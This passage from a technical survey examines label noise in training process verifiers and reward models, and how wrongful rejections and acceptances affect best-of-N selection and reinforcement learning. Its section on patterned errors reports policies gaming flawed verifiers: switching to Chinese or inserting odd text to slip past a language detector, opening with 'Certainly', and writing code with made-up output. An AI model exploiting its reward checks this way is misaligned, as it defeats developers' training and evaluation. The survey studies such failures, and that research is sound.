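The experiments fit that reading. Li and colleagues trained verifiers from four base models on problems that combine text and images, with 16 continuations per step. On a test with human step labels, the BetaPRM verifiers had an average F1 of 61.9, against 61.6 for the same models trained on soft labels. This F1 measures the classification of single steps and is not comparable with ProcessBench scores. Best-of-16 accuracy improved more, by 1.3 to 3.4 points depending on the base model. But the soft-label verifiers chose the answer with the highest average score, while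 BetaPRM's selection rule also subtracted a penalty for uncertain steps, so the gain may owe as much to that rule as to better training.

### Learning the labels from clean outcomes

Unit tests give fairly reliable labels for finished programs but none for their parts. *DreamPRM-Code* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) uses the finished programs to correct the labels of the parts. It prompts a model to write each program as a series of functions and treats each function as a step. Monte Carlo continuations give each step an initial label, which the method then adjusts as if it were a parameter of the model.

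There are two nested problems. The inner one trains the verifier, with parameters $\theta$, on the steps $X$ and their current labels $Y$. The outer one changes $Y$ so that the resulting verifier does better on finished programs, $X_{\text{clean}}$, with their test results, $Y_{\text{clean}}$:

$$\min_Y\; L\big(f_{\theta^*(Y)}(X_{\text{clean}}),\, Y_{\text{clean}}\big), \qquad \theta^*(Y) = \arg\min_\theta L\big(f_\theta(X),\, Y\big)$$

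In practice, the procedure alternates small updates to the verifier and to the labels. If labelling a certain kind of helper function as wrong makes the verifier reject programs that pass their tests, the labels for those functions gradually move towards "correct". Labels can also move the other way. The correction depends on whether a finished program's result is a good indication of whether its parts are correct, and on tests that catch faulty programs, which many tests fail to do.

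With four candidate programs per problem, the programs chosen by the corrected verifier solved 80.9% of 131 test problems, compared with 80.2% for a verifier trained on uncorrected labels. This difference of one problem is too small to judge whether the correction helped, and no test measured step errors.

### Making negatives that need no checking

All the methods above start with doubtful negatives. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (Chi and Wang, 2026) instead creates wrong steps on purpose. The method takes a chain of logical deductions verified by a symbolic prover and corrupts one step, for instance by altering its conclusion or applying a rule backwards. The prover then recomputes the later steps as if the corrupted one were true. When the corruption changes a conclusion, the prover also checks whether the new conclusion follows from the earlier steps,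 and the method discards the example if it does. Finally, a language model turns the original and corrupted chains into ordinary prose with the same names and background.

In the notebook problem, this would mean replacing 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 with 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 and continuing to 14 + 6 = 20. The first wrong step is known without a completer, and the right and wrong versions share their wording, so the verifier cannot use style to tell them apart. A faulty translation into prose could still make a label wrong. The verifier may also learn to recognize the templates used to produce the corruptions, which Chi and Wang concede do not cover the full range of mistakes that language models make.

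With the base models as selectors, best-of-8 accuracy averaged 52.8% for Llama and 56.7% for Qwen across seven sets of logic problems. Training raised these figures to 59.1% and 61.5%. The best verifiers trained on other data reached 57.5% and 61.0%, so the Qwen model's advantage over them is small. On ProcessBench, training on 20,000 synthetic examples raised the Llama model's F1 from 4.1 to 19.2. Some of what it learned from logic carried over to mathematics, but verifiers trained on ordinary, noisy mathematical labels score higher, so clean negatives from logic do not replace negatives from mathematics.

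Gadetsky and colleagues do without labels and reference answers. Their method asks how plausible a language model finds each possible position $j$ of the first mistake. It inserts a plus sign after every step before $j$ and a minus sign after step $j$, and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to those signs:

$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+$$

If $j$ stands for "no mistake", every step gets a plus. The method scores several solutions in one long text, so that the model judges each in light of the others. It then uses reinforcement learning to train a copy of the model to choose positions with a high joint score. The joint score could become very high when every solution in the batch received the same position, and this flaw needed a separate fix.

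The unsupervised verifier reached an average F1 of 48.4 on ProcessBench, compared with 37.2 for the same 14B model judging solutions one at a time. For best-of-8 selection it scored 60.1%, and a verifier trained on human labels for the same solutions scored 60.0%. Eight other verifiers scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, so this test hardly distinguished any of them. The unsupervised verifier was more robust as a reward for reinforcement learning: training a 7B mathematics model against it ran to the end, while training against the verifier built on human labels collapsed within 50 iterations.

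A completer's failures don't affect these labels, but the model's own systematic errors do. If the model scores an unusual but valid step as implausible, training will make the verifier reject that step with more confidence. Joint scoring reduces this risk only if the other solutions in the batch lead the model to score the step as more plausible.

### Which label errors the gains came from

Only one of these gains clearly comes from removing false positive labels. Xie and colleagues' filter, which can do nothing else to a label, raised F1 by 14 points. The best evidence that removing false negatives helps comes from the Qwen team, who replaced Monte Carlo labels with a judge's. The entire average improvement came from accepting correct solutions, although the labels changed in both directions. Xie and colleagues' second stage targets false negatives, but its gain came mostly from finding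 mistakes, so it is doubtful that removing false negatives explains it.

The other comparisons change either too much at once or too little to separate the two. A direct test would keep the solutions fixed, recheck only the steps labelled 0, change any incorrect labels to 1, and retrain the model. None of these projects has reported such a test.

In the table, arrows run from the comparison method to the corrected one. Scores are comparable only within a row.

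| Correction | Extra information | Label errors targeted | Step-error F1 | Best-of-N accuracy | Source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels instead of Monte Carlo (Zhang and colleagues, Qwen) | 72B judge | Both | 40.1 → 46.5 | 65.9% → 65.3% | Probably fewer false negatives |
| Agreement filter (Zhang and colleagues, Qwen) | 72B judge | Both | 40.1 → about the judge's level | Little change | Cannot tell |
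| Rescaling and dropping hard questions (Ding and colleagues) | Success rate on each question | Both | 52.5 → 60.8 | 69.0% → 70.3% | Cannot tell |
| Filtering self-corrected continuations (Xie and colleagues) | 7B judge | False positives | 30.4 → 44.3 | 71.5% → 74.7% | Fewer false positives |
| Relabelling disputed steps (Xie and colleagues) | None | Mainly false negatives | 44.3 → 57.4 | 74.7% → 75.9% | Cannot tell |
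| Stronger generator (ReARTeR) | GPT-4o | False negatives | None reported | None reported | Cannot tell |
| Success counts (Li and colleagues) | None | Sampling noise | 61.6 → 61.9 | Up 1.3 to 3.4 points | Cannot tell |
| Labels learned from clean outcomes (DreamPRM-Code) | Unit tests | Both | None reported | 80.2% → 80.9% | Gain of one problem |
| Verified corrupted steps (Chi and Wang) | Symbolic prover | False negatives | 4.1 → 19.2 | 52.8% → 59.1%, 56.7% → 61.5% | Cannot tell |
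| Unsupervised joint scoring (Gadetsky and colleagues) | None | Avoids completer errors | 37.2 → 48.4 | 60.1%, against 60.0% with human labels | Cannot tell |

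## Experiments with preference pairs and one-sided feedback

Step-label corrections are meant to fix correct steps that were labeled 0. A developer who trains on preference pairs only labels one response as better than the other, without marking either as wrong. The verifier still learns whatever distinguishes the two models' responses, which may have little to do with correctness.

### What a pair teaches

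The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so what a pair teaches depends on how its responses differ.

Suppose a strong model answers 80% of problems correctly and a weak one 60%, independently of each other, and the developer always prefers the strong model's response.

| | Weak model right | Weak model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model right | 48%, no difference | 32%, ordered correctly |
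| Strong model wrong | 12%, reversed | 8%, no difference |

In 56% of the pairs, both responses are right or both are wrong, so a model can learn only style or some quality other than correctness from these ties. Ties are more common in practice because both models tend to solve the easy problems. The share of correctly ordered pairs still exceeds the share of reversed pairs by 20 percentage points, because this difference equals the gap in accuracy between the models.

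A verifier that looked only at correctness would learn from the 44% of pairs in which one answer is right and the other is wrong. The strong model's answer is the right one in 32 of every 44 such pairs, or 73%, so the loss is lowest when a right answer scores $\log(32/12) = 0.98$ above a wrong one, which is the correct order. Labelling by source, with equal numbers of responses from each model, would give right answers a probability of 0.57 and wrong ones 0.33, which is also a gap of 0.98 in raw score. Using the weaker claim in preference pairs therefore avoids assigning a false probability to correct responses, but it does not make the verifier any better at telling right from wrong.

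Pairing also does not protect against superficial cues. Suppose exactly one response in each pair has a tidy layout, and it is the strong model's in 90% of pairs. If layout is unrelated to correctness within each model's responses, the best-fitting verifier adds $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ to a response's score for a tidy layout and 0.98 for a right answer. A tidy wrong answer scores 1.22 higher than an untidy right one. Layout outweighs correctness whenever the tidy response is the strong model's in more than 73% of pairs.

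### Early uses of model strength as a label

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, trained a reward model on pairs of responses from stronger and weaker models. Their method, ALMoST, assumes that a larger model with more and better examples in its prompt gives a better response than a smaller model with fewer. They filtered the comparisons before training because this assumption often fails for individual prompts.

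*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, which uses no separate reward model. SPIN labels human-written responses as preferred over the policy's own, updates the policy on these pairs, and repeats the process with responses from the updated policy. As in adversarial imitation, the objective is to match the human data, and the labels become less accurate as the policy improves.

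### Learning from weak and weaker responses

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* tests the same assumption on models that are no better than the one in training. The researchers started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a model with 8 billion parameters that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. For about 265,000 prompts they collected one response from a small model and one from the next smaller model in the same family, and always preferred the larger model's. They then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the Bradley–Terry loss with the score

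$$s(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of its starting point and $\beta$ sets the scale.

The comparison was with the original Tülu 3 preference data, whose responses come partly from models with 70 billion parameters or more. GPT-4o graded the responses for about $10,000. The table gives the average score on 11 benchmarks and statistics on the chosen and rejected responses. Lengths are in tokens, and the last column counts distinct two-token sequences.

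| Preference data | Average score | Mean length, chosen / rejected | Distinct sequences, chosen / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 | | |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 777 / 1,318 | 5.1 / 4.6 million |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 779 / 1,041 | 6.9 / 5.9 million |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 709 / 777 | 6.6 / 5.1 million |
| Tülu 3 data | 63.0 | 444 / 441 | 11.0 / 10.9 million |

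Training on the best weak pairs matched training on the expensive data. Qwen 2.5 3B scores 57.5 on the same benchmarks, about the same as the starting model, so the policy ended up well above both models it learned from. In a pilot study with Llama 3.1 8B, supervised training on weaker models' chosen responses lowered the average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while preference training on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

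Many of these pairs must have had the wrong order. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Qwen 2.5 3B is right 77.7% of the time and the 1.5B model 66.2%. If their errors were independent, 26% of pairs would have the correct order, 15% would be reversed and 59% would tie. GPT-4o agreed with the preference for the larger model in 80.5% of pairs. Retraining with GPT-4o's labels gave 62.9, slightly less than the 63.4 with the original labels, so the disputed labels did little harm.

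The rejected responses were 10% to 70% longer in all three weak datasets but contained fewer distinct sequences. The researchers suggest that small models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. They did not measure repetition directly, and a smaller range of phrasing would also produce fewer distinct sequences. Length alone cannot explain the gains, since the pairs with the largest difference in length produced the smallest improvement.

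A controlled experiment shows how readily preference training picks up style. Llama 3.2 3B normally writes 5.9 sections with bold headings per response. After training on pairs in which the preferred response had three sections and the other had two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. After training on pairs in which both responses had three sections, it wrote 6.1.

Labelling the larger model's response as better can also be wrong for a particular quality. Qwen 2.5 3B has an average score of 57.6 for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), compared with 71.1 for the 1.5B model. Training on pairs that favoured the 3B model lowered the policy's score from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1, so the prompts that the two datasets share may account for much of the drop.

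### Why a policy can tolerate more than a verifier

The same work includes a proof for logistic regression that explains how a student can learn from two teachers weaker than itself. Let $a_0$, $a_c$ and $a_r$ be the cosine similarities between a perfect classifier and the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Let $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ be the parts of their normalised weights that point in other directions, which represent their errors. The student improves if

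$$(a_c - a_r)(1 - a_0^2) - a_0 \langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r \rangle > 0$$

and training stops early enough. The first term is the useful signal from the gap between the teachers. The second is harmful if the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's own errors. In a space with many dimensions, random errors rarely line up, so the signal usually wins. Examples on which the teachers agree have no effect at all.

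This last simplification does not hold for language models, because two correct responses still differ in wording and the loss acts on that difference. The stylistic differences between a larger and a smaller model are also systematic. A policy may benefit from learning the larger model's style, since clearer or less repetitive writing improves scores on many benchmarks. But a verifier that has to find the one correct answer among eight from the same policy needs to judge correctness, and a preference for the larger model's style could mislead it.

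The delta learning experiments trained no separate verifier, and the benchmarks measured the policies' outputs. The DPO score above could serve as a verifier, but good outputs from the policy do not show that this score ranks right answers above wrong ones. A direct test would train a reward model on weak-over-weaker pairs and have it choose between a right and a wrong answer from the same model. The test could also compare this reward model with one trained only on pairs that differ in correctness. RARO's pairwise critic can declare a tie, an option the Bradley–Terry loss lacks.

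Gains for policies grew with the difference in quality between the two responses up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Training the policy to prefer responses from Qwen 2.5 72B over those from the 32B or 14B model made it worse than it was before training. The researchers suspect this happened because training lowered the probability of rejected responses that were far better than anything the policy could write.

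### Making preference optimization robust

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, analyse what reversed pairs do to DPO. If the true probability that one response is better is $P$ and a share $\eta$ of labels are flipped at random, the best-fitting model learns

$$P_\eta = P + (1 - 2P)\,\eta$$

In the example with the strong and weak models, 12 of the 44 pairs that differ in correctness are reversed, so $\eta = 0.27$. A preference that is certain ($P = 1$) becomes 0.73, which is weaker but not reversed.

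With finite data, DPO shares a weakness of cross-entropy, since the pairs whose labels the policy most strongly disagrees with get the largest gradients. Let $u$ be the probability that the policy assigns to the label being wrong. DPO's weight is proportional to $u$, while ROPO uses

$$w = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\, u\,\bigl(1 + \alpha(1-u)\bigr)$$

With $\alpha = 5$, this weight peaks at $u = 0.6$ and falls to 0.56 of its maximum as $u$ approaches 1. The method also alternates between training and discarding a fixed share of the pairs, those with the highest loss. Liang and colleagues report that flipping 40% of the labels lowered the win rate of models trained this way by at most 4%.

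These experiments used randomly flipped labels. When the errors follow a pattern, filtering has the same weakness as relabelling. Once the policy prefers the strong model's layout, the filter discards the pairs that could correct that preference.

### Findings that a report leaves out

Medical reports have one-sided errors because a doctor may see something and not mention it. In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists re-examine a sample of chest X-rays. The original reports left out 14 of the 32 enlarged hearts that at least one radiologist marked, and 16 of 142 cases of fluid around the lungs.

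Their method, PU-DPO, builds each pair by editing a single draft report so that one version mentions a finding and the other omits it. Because both versions come from the same draft, their source gives no clue to the label. When the original report doesn't mention the finding, ordinary DPO prefers the version that omits it, while PU-DPO treats the case as unlabeled. PU-DPO applies the unbiased positive-unlabeled loss to the preference probability, using the share of images that show the finding as the class prior.

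To measure the effect, Kobayashi and colleagues removed the mention of a finding from up to 30% of confirmed cases. They balanced the data so that the true prior was 0.5 and gave PU-DPO this value. Dr-DPO is a general-purpose robust variant of DPO that gives less weight to high-loss pairs. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the trained model reports, and specificity is the share of healthy images on which it reports no finding.

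| Training | Fluid: sensitivity | Fluid: specificity | Enlarged heart: sensitivity | Enlarged heart: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no omissions | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| DPO, 30% omitted | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Dr-DPO, 30% omitted | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| PU-DPO, 30% omitted | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

The correction restored the sensitivity lost to omissions. Dr-DPO did not, as one would expect of a method given no information about the direction or amount of the noise.

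The prior matters as much in these experiments as in the theory. With 20% of mentions removed, setting the prior to 0.4 lowered sensitivity for fluid from 0.76 to 0.69, the same as ordinary DPO. Setting it to 0.6 raised sensitivity to 0.81 but lowered specificity by two points. The paper's appendix therefore recommends erring on the high side, although its main text calls a low estimate the safe choice.

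The team estimated the priors for real reports with a classifier that separates images whose reports mention a finding from the rest. The estimates ranged from 9% to 17%. Across two datasets, three base models and three findings, PU-DPO beat ordinary DPO in 17 of 18 comparisons and tied in the other. The average gain was 1.7 points of F1. This test used only reports that explicitly state whether the finding is present, so it does not measure how many omitted findings the model recovers.

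On 500 images labelled by five radiologists, PU-DPO recovered more omitted findings than ordinary DPO overall, but not more enlarged hearts. A statistical test showed that the enlarged hearts missing from reports looked different from those that doctors had mentioned, but detected no such difference for the other two findings. The failure thus occurred where the labelled positives were not a random sample, but the set is too small to show that this caused it.

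### Other people's writing as negative examples

KTO and BCO, two standard methods for training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, can fit a model to one user by treating all other users' texts as negative examples. This also penalises good writing habits that all users share.

Ma and colleagues tested KTO and BCO as baselines on five writing tasks, scoring each output by its word overlap with what the user had written (ROUGE-1). Supervised training on the user's own texts averaged 33.8 across the tasks. Adding other users' texts as negatives lowered the average to 32.4 with KTO and 33.3 with BCO, while using the same kind of data with the positive-unlabeled correction raised it to 35.9.

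The overlap coefficient that replaces the class prior was estimated with Elkan and Noto's method. A classifier learns to tell the user's texts from other people's. The coefficient is the classifier's average score on the other people's texts divided by its average score on held-out texts by the user. A higher coefficient worked best when the researchers deliberately chose similar users as the contrast.

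### Copies, clicks and silence

A chatbot's operator can see when a user copies a response. A copy suggests that the response was good, but most good responses prompt no action. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, train a reward model called ImplicitRM on such records. It estimates the probability $\hat y$ that a response is good and, separately, the probability $\hat t$ that the user would act on a good one. An uncopied response then counts as good with weight

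$$w = \frac{\hat y\,(1-\hat t)}{1-\hat y\,\hat t}$$

and as bad with weight $1-w$. This is Elkan and Noto's reweighting with a separate labelling frequency for each response. The two estimates and the weights improve together during training, so the developer supplies no prior.

The weakness is the same ambiguity that leaves the class prior undetermined, because the copy rate gives only the product of the probability that a response is good and the probability that a good response is copied. If users copy 40% of responses of a certain kind, it may be that 80% are good and half of the good ones are copied, which gives an uncopied response a weight of 0.67. It may also be that 40% are good and all of the good ones are copied, which gives a weight of zero. The paper's proof that the loss is unbiased assumes that the weights are correct.

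Wang and colleagues hid labels in three datasets with explicit ratings. The table shows how much of the variation in the true labels each reward model explained ($R^2$, where 1 is perfect).

| Training | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| All uncopied responses count as bad | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Non-negative positive-unlabeled loss | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

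On the first two datasets, the standard positive-unlabeled loss achieved more than 80% of ImplicitRM's gain over the naive baseline. In the simulation, the chance of feedback depended only on whether the response was good, so all good responses were equally likely to receive a positive label. The experiment therefore does not test the main reason for estimating $\hat t$ separately, which is that users copy some kinds of good response more than others.

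$R^2$ also penalises scores that are too low even if their order is correct, and the naive baseline should produce such scores. Some of the gain may therefore come from rescaling rather than better ranking. Still, a 7-billion-parameter policy gave safe responses to 92.6% of the HarmBench test prompts after reinforcement learning with ImplicitRM, compared with 83.8% with the naive baseline.

An ablation was meant to separate the effect of hidden positives from that of unequal feedback rates, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which component each variant lacks. A variant that ignores hidden positives has exactly the same loss as the naive baseline, yet both variants scored higher than that baseline.

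### Estimating flip rates from a few checked labels

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) handles labels that can be wrong in either direction, at rates that vary by response. The baseline trains on the noisy labels as given, so it corresponds to treating unlabeled examples as negative only when all the errors are false negatives. The method needs a small set of checked labels, which was 5% of the training data in the experiments.

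A small network predicts the two flip rates, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_0$, for each response. Substituting the noisy label for the noisy probability in Menon and colleagues' formula gives a recovered label. With $\rho_1 = 0.375$ and $\rho_0 = 0$, a 1 becomes 1.6 and a 0 stays 0, so the recovered labels of good responses average 1. Training adjusts the predicted rates to make the responses and their recovered labels as similar as possible to the checked set. Optimal transport measures this similarity by finding the lowest total mismatch when matching one set of points to the other. The mismatch between two points is larger if their labels differ or their responses have different meanings. The reward model then learns from Natarajan and colleagues' corrected loss, with separate rates for each response.

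The table again gives $R^2$. These scores are not comparable with those for implicit feedback, because the simulated noise is different.

| Training | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels as given | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| One flip rate for all, corrected loss | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Separate rates, forward correction | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| TrainRef, the best rival with checked labels | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
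| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Replacing each response's separate rate with a single one hurt results more than replacing the corrected loss did. But the single rate was also the same for good and bad responses, so this comparison does not isolate the benefit of giving each response its own rate. A fairer comparison would have used one rate for good responses and another for bad ones.

Pan and colleagues generated the noise from another reward model's predictions, so the flip rates were probably easier to predict from a response's content than they would be with human mistakes. The main comparison does not include a reward model trained only on the checked 5%, so it is unclear how much the noisy labels added. Extra checked labels made almost no difference when 5% of labels were flipped but helped noticeably at 15%. The method scores single responses, and the researchers leave extending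 it to preference pairs for future work.

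## What wrongful rejections do to answer selection and reinforcement learning

In most experiments on how verifier errors affect reinforcement learning, researchers take a reliable checker, deliberately flip some of its verdicts, and measure what the policy learns. These experiments show the effect of a given pattern of wrongful rejections. Because they don't involve training a verifier, they do not show which pattern a verifier would learn from mislabelled data.

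### Picking the best of N answers

Suppose a verifier only accepts or rejects, and the developer picks at random among the accepted answers. Let $a$ be the share of the policy's answers to a question that are correct, $\rho^-$ the rate of wrongful rejection and $\rho^+$ the rate of wrongful acceptance. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, prove that the two errors behave differently as N grows. If the verifier makes only wrongful acceptances, the chance of picking a correct answer levels off at

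$$\frac{a}{a + (1-a)\,\rho^+}$$

If a verifier's only errors are wrongful rejections, its chance of accepting at least one correct answer still approaches 1 as the number of samples grows, but more slowly than a perfect verifier's. When each sample has a probability $a = 0.2$ of being correct, a perfect verifier has an 83% chance with eight samples. A verifier that rejects half of the correct answers has a 57% chance, and needs about 17 samples to reach 83%.

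The theorem treats one error at a time. When a verifier makes both, the limit becomes

$$\frac{a\,(1-\rho^-)}{a\,(1-\rho^-) + (1-a)\,\rho^+}$$

With $a = 0.2$ and $\rho^+ = 0.1$, the ceiling is 71% if the verifier rejects no correct answers and 56% if it rejects half of them. Wrongful rejections therefore also lower the ceiling when the verifier accepts some wrong answers, as nearly every real verifier does, and extra samples cannot make up that loss.

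The theorem also assumes the same error rates on every question. If a verifier rejects every correct answer to a question, perhaps because its training labels marked the only workable approach as wrong, drawing more samples does not help.

Most trained verifiers give graded scores, and best-of-N selection uses only the order of those scores. Lowering the scores of all correct answers by the same factor is therefore harmless unless the developer multiplies step scores. In that case, the lower scores penalise long solutions.

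### Why random errors shrink the learning signal

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method of reinforcement learning for language models, samples a group of answers to each question and compares their rewards. Answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

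Suppose the verifier's errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether the answer is correct. A correct answer then earns an average reward of $1-\rho^-$ and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. With $r^*$ for the true reward and $\tilde r$ for the one the verifier gives,

$$E[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

Subtracting the group's mean removes the constant $\rho^+$. The remaining difference between correct and wrong answers is the true difference multiplied by

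$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

For example, suppose a verifier rejects 30% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, and the policy is right half the time. Correct answers earn 0.7 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so the mean reward is 0.4. The average advantage (reward minus the mean) is then +0.3 for correct answers and −0.3 for wrong ones, which is $J = 0.6$ times the +0.5 and −0.5 that a perfect verifier would give. At $J = 0$ there is no average signal, and when $J$ is negative, training favors wrong answers.

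The division by the standard deviation complicates this. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the gap in average advantage between correct and wrong answers is $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. That makes the cost of each error depend on how accurate the policy already is:

| Policy's accuracy | No errors | 30% of correct answers rejected | 30% of wrong answers accepted |
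|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 2.74 | 1.45 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.45 | 2.74 |

$J$ is 0.7 in both noisy columns. When correct answers are rare, the wrong answers that the verifier accepts outnumber them. Once nearly every answer is correct, the correct answers it rejects outnumber the few real mistakes. In Rad and colleagues' model, the policy's remaining error late in training shrinks as $1/t^2$, where $t$ is training time, if the verifier never rejects a correct answer, but only as $1/t$ if it sometimes does. With such rejections, cutting the error by a factor of 100 means multiplying the training time by 100 instead of 10.

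These formulas assume large groups, but real runs often use eight answers or fewer. If the verifier rejects all eight, every advantage is zero and the question gives the policy no training signal. If all eight are correct and the verifier rejects one, that one gets an advantage of −2.6 and the others get +0.4, so training strongly penalizes a correct answer. These effects cancel out over many groups if the rejections are random, but add up if the verifier always rejects the same kind of answer.

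### Experiments with randomly flipped rewards

Rad and colleagues tested their prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 10,000 Python programming problems for 1,410 steps, with eight answers per problem. They flipped the unit tests' verdicts at fixed rates and repeated each setting five times. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

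| $J$ | Wrongful acceptances | Wrongful rejections | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

As predicted, the sign of $J$ determined the direction of learning. In theory, noise with a positive $J$ also delays learning without changing where it ends. The runs were too short to confirm this, since the noisy ones ended below the clean one and might or might not have caught up. Many developers also penalize drift from the starting model. With that penalty, according to Rad and colleagues' own analysis, the policy settles at an accuracy that depends on $J$, and longer training does not close the gap between noisy and clean training.

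Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, asked whether it matters how the flips are grouped. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 374 short Python problems and scored it by the share of unit tests its programs passed on 90 others. In one version, they flipped the results of all answers to a problem together. Flipping a group reverses the sign of every advantage in it, so with a flip probability $p$ the average advantage is $(1-2p)$ times the clean one. In another, they flipped each program's results separately.

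At a 10% flip rate, the best score was 0.891 with whole groups flipped and 0.864 with single programs flipped, compared with 0.900 without noise. At rates up to 30%, whole-group flips lowered the score by about two points or less on average, although the confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of nearly three. At 40% the loss was substantial. A real verifier that misjudges one unusual answer in a group resembles single-program flipping, the more harmful version. Both versions flip "right" and "wrong" verdicts equally often, so the results don't separate the effect of wrongful rejections from that of wrongful acceptances.

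Tolerance also varies with the model. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a Qwen2.5 model trained with 40% of rewards flipped scored within four points of its result with clean rewards, while a Llama 3.1 model collapsed at 30%. Of the 46 studies in their survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Some Qwen models improve on old mathematics benchmarks even under random rewards, possibly because they saw the problems in pretraining. Their robustness is therefore weak evidence that other models would tolerate the same noise.

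### Errors that follow a pattern

A policy can learn to avoid wrongful rejections only if they follow a consistent pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and consistent errors on sums of three to six decimal numbers, where they could check every answer exactly. They trained two models for 500 steps with four answers per question. In some runs they flipped verdicts at random, and in others they tied the errors to a visible property of the answer, such as the LaTeX marker that opens a displayed formula. The table gives the share of single attempts that were right on new questions.

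| Verifier error during training | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects answers with the formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects answers without the formula marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
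| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The patterned rejections did little lasting harm in three of the four runs, because the policies switched to an accepted format and kept learning. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed training. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model found odd insertions that got past the language detector. In the fourth run, however, OLMo lost nine points when it had to use the formula marker, so a forced change of style can hurt performance.

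To escape the effect of wrongful rejections, the policy also needs an alternative answer that the verifier accepts. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a verifier rejects every answer in a domain, the policy gets no signal there and stops improving.

Patterned acceptances did far more damage. When policies could earn the reward by opening with "Certainly", nearly every answer earned a 1, which left them little to learn from. The "python" trigger led to collapse because the policies began to write code with made-up output, a habit that correlated with wrong answers. On this account, the effect depends on whether the rewarded habit correlates with correct or wrong work, and on how common the habit is to begin with.

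With real verifiers, the overall error rate predicts the result even less well. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions, with various language models grading answers against a list of criteria. They measured each grader's agreement with three frontier models, which also scored the trained policies. Two graders had an F1 of about 0.76 on the hard medical questions. Training against one of them, Gemma 4 26B, gave some of the best results, while training against the other, Qwen3 8B, left the policy worse than before. Training against a very weak grader, with an F1 of 0.54, left the smallest policy well below its starting point. They did not examine how each kind of error affected training, so it is unclear whether wrongful rejections or wrongful acceptances did the harm.

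### The dispute over which error costs more

Agrawal and colleagues argue that developers should concentrate on wrongful acceptances. They reason that rejecting a correct step makes a search try something else, while accepting a wrong step lets the search continue from the mistake and, in reinforcement learning, leads the policy to repeat it. They also find that current process reward models err mostly by accepting wrong steps. On PRMBench, a test of step judgments, one of the Qwen team's verifiers accepted 95% of correct steps but rejected only 31% of wrong ones.

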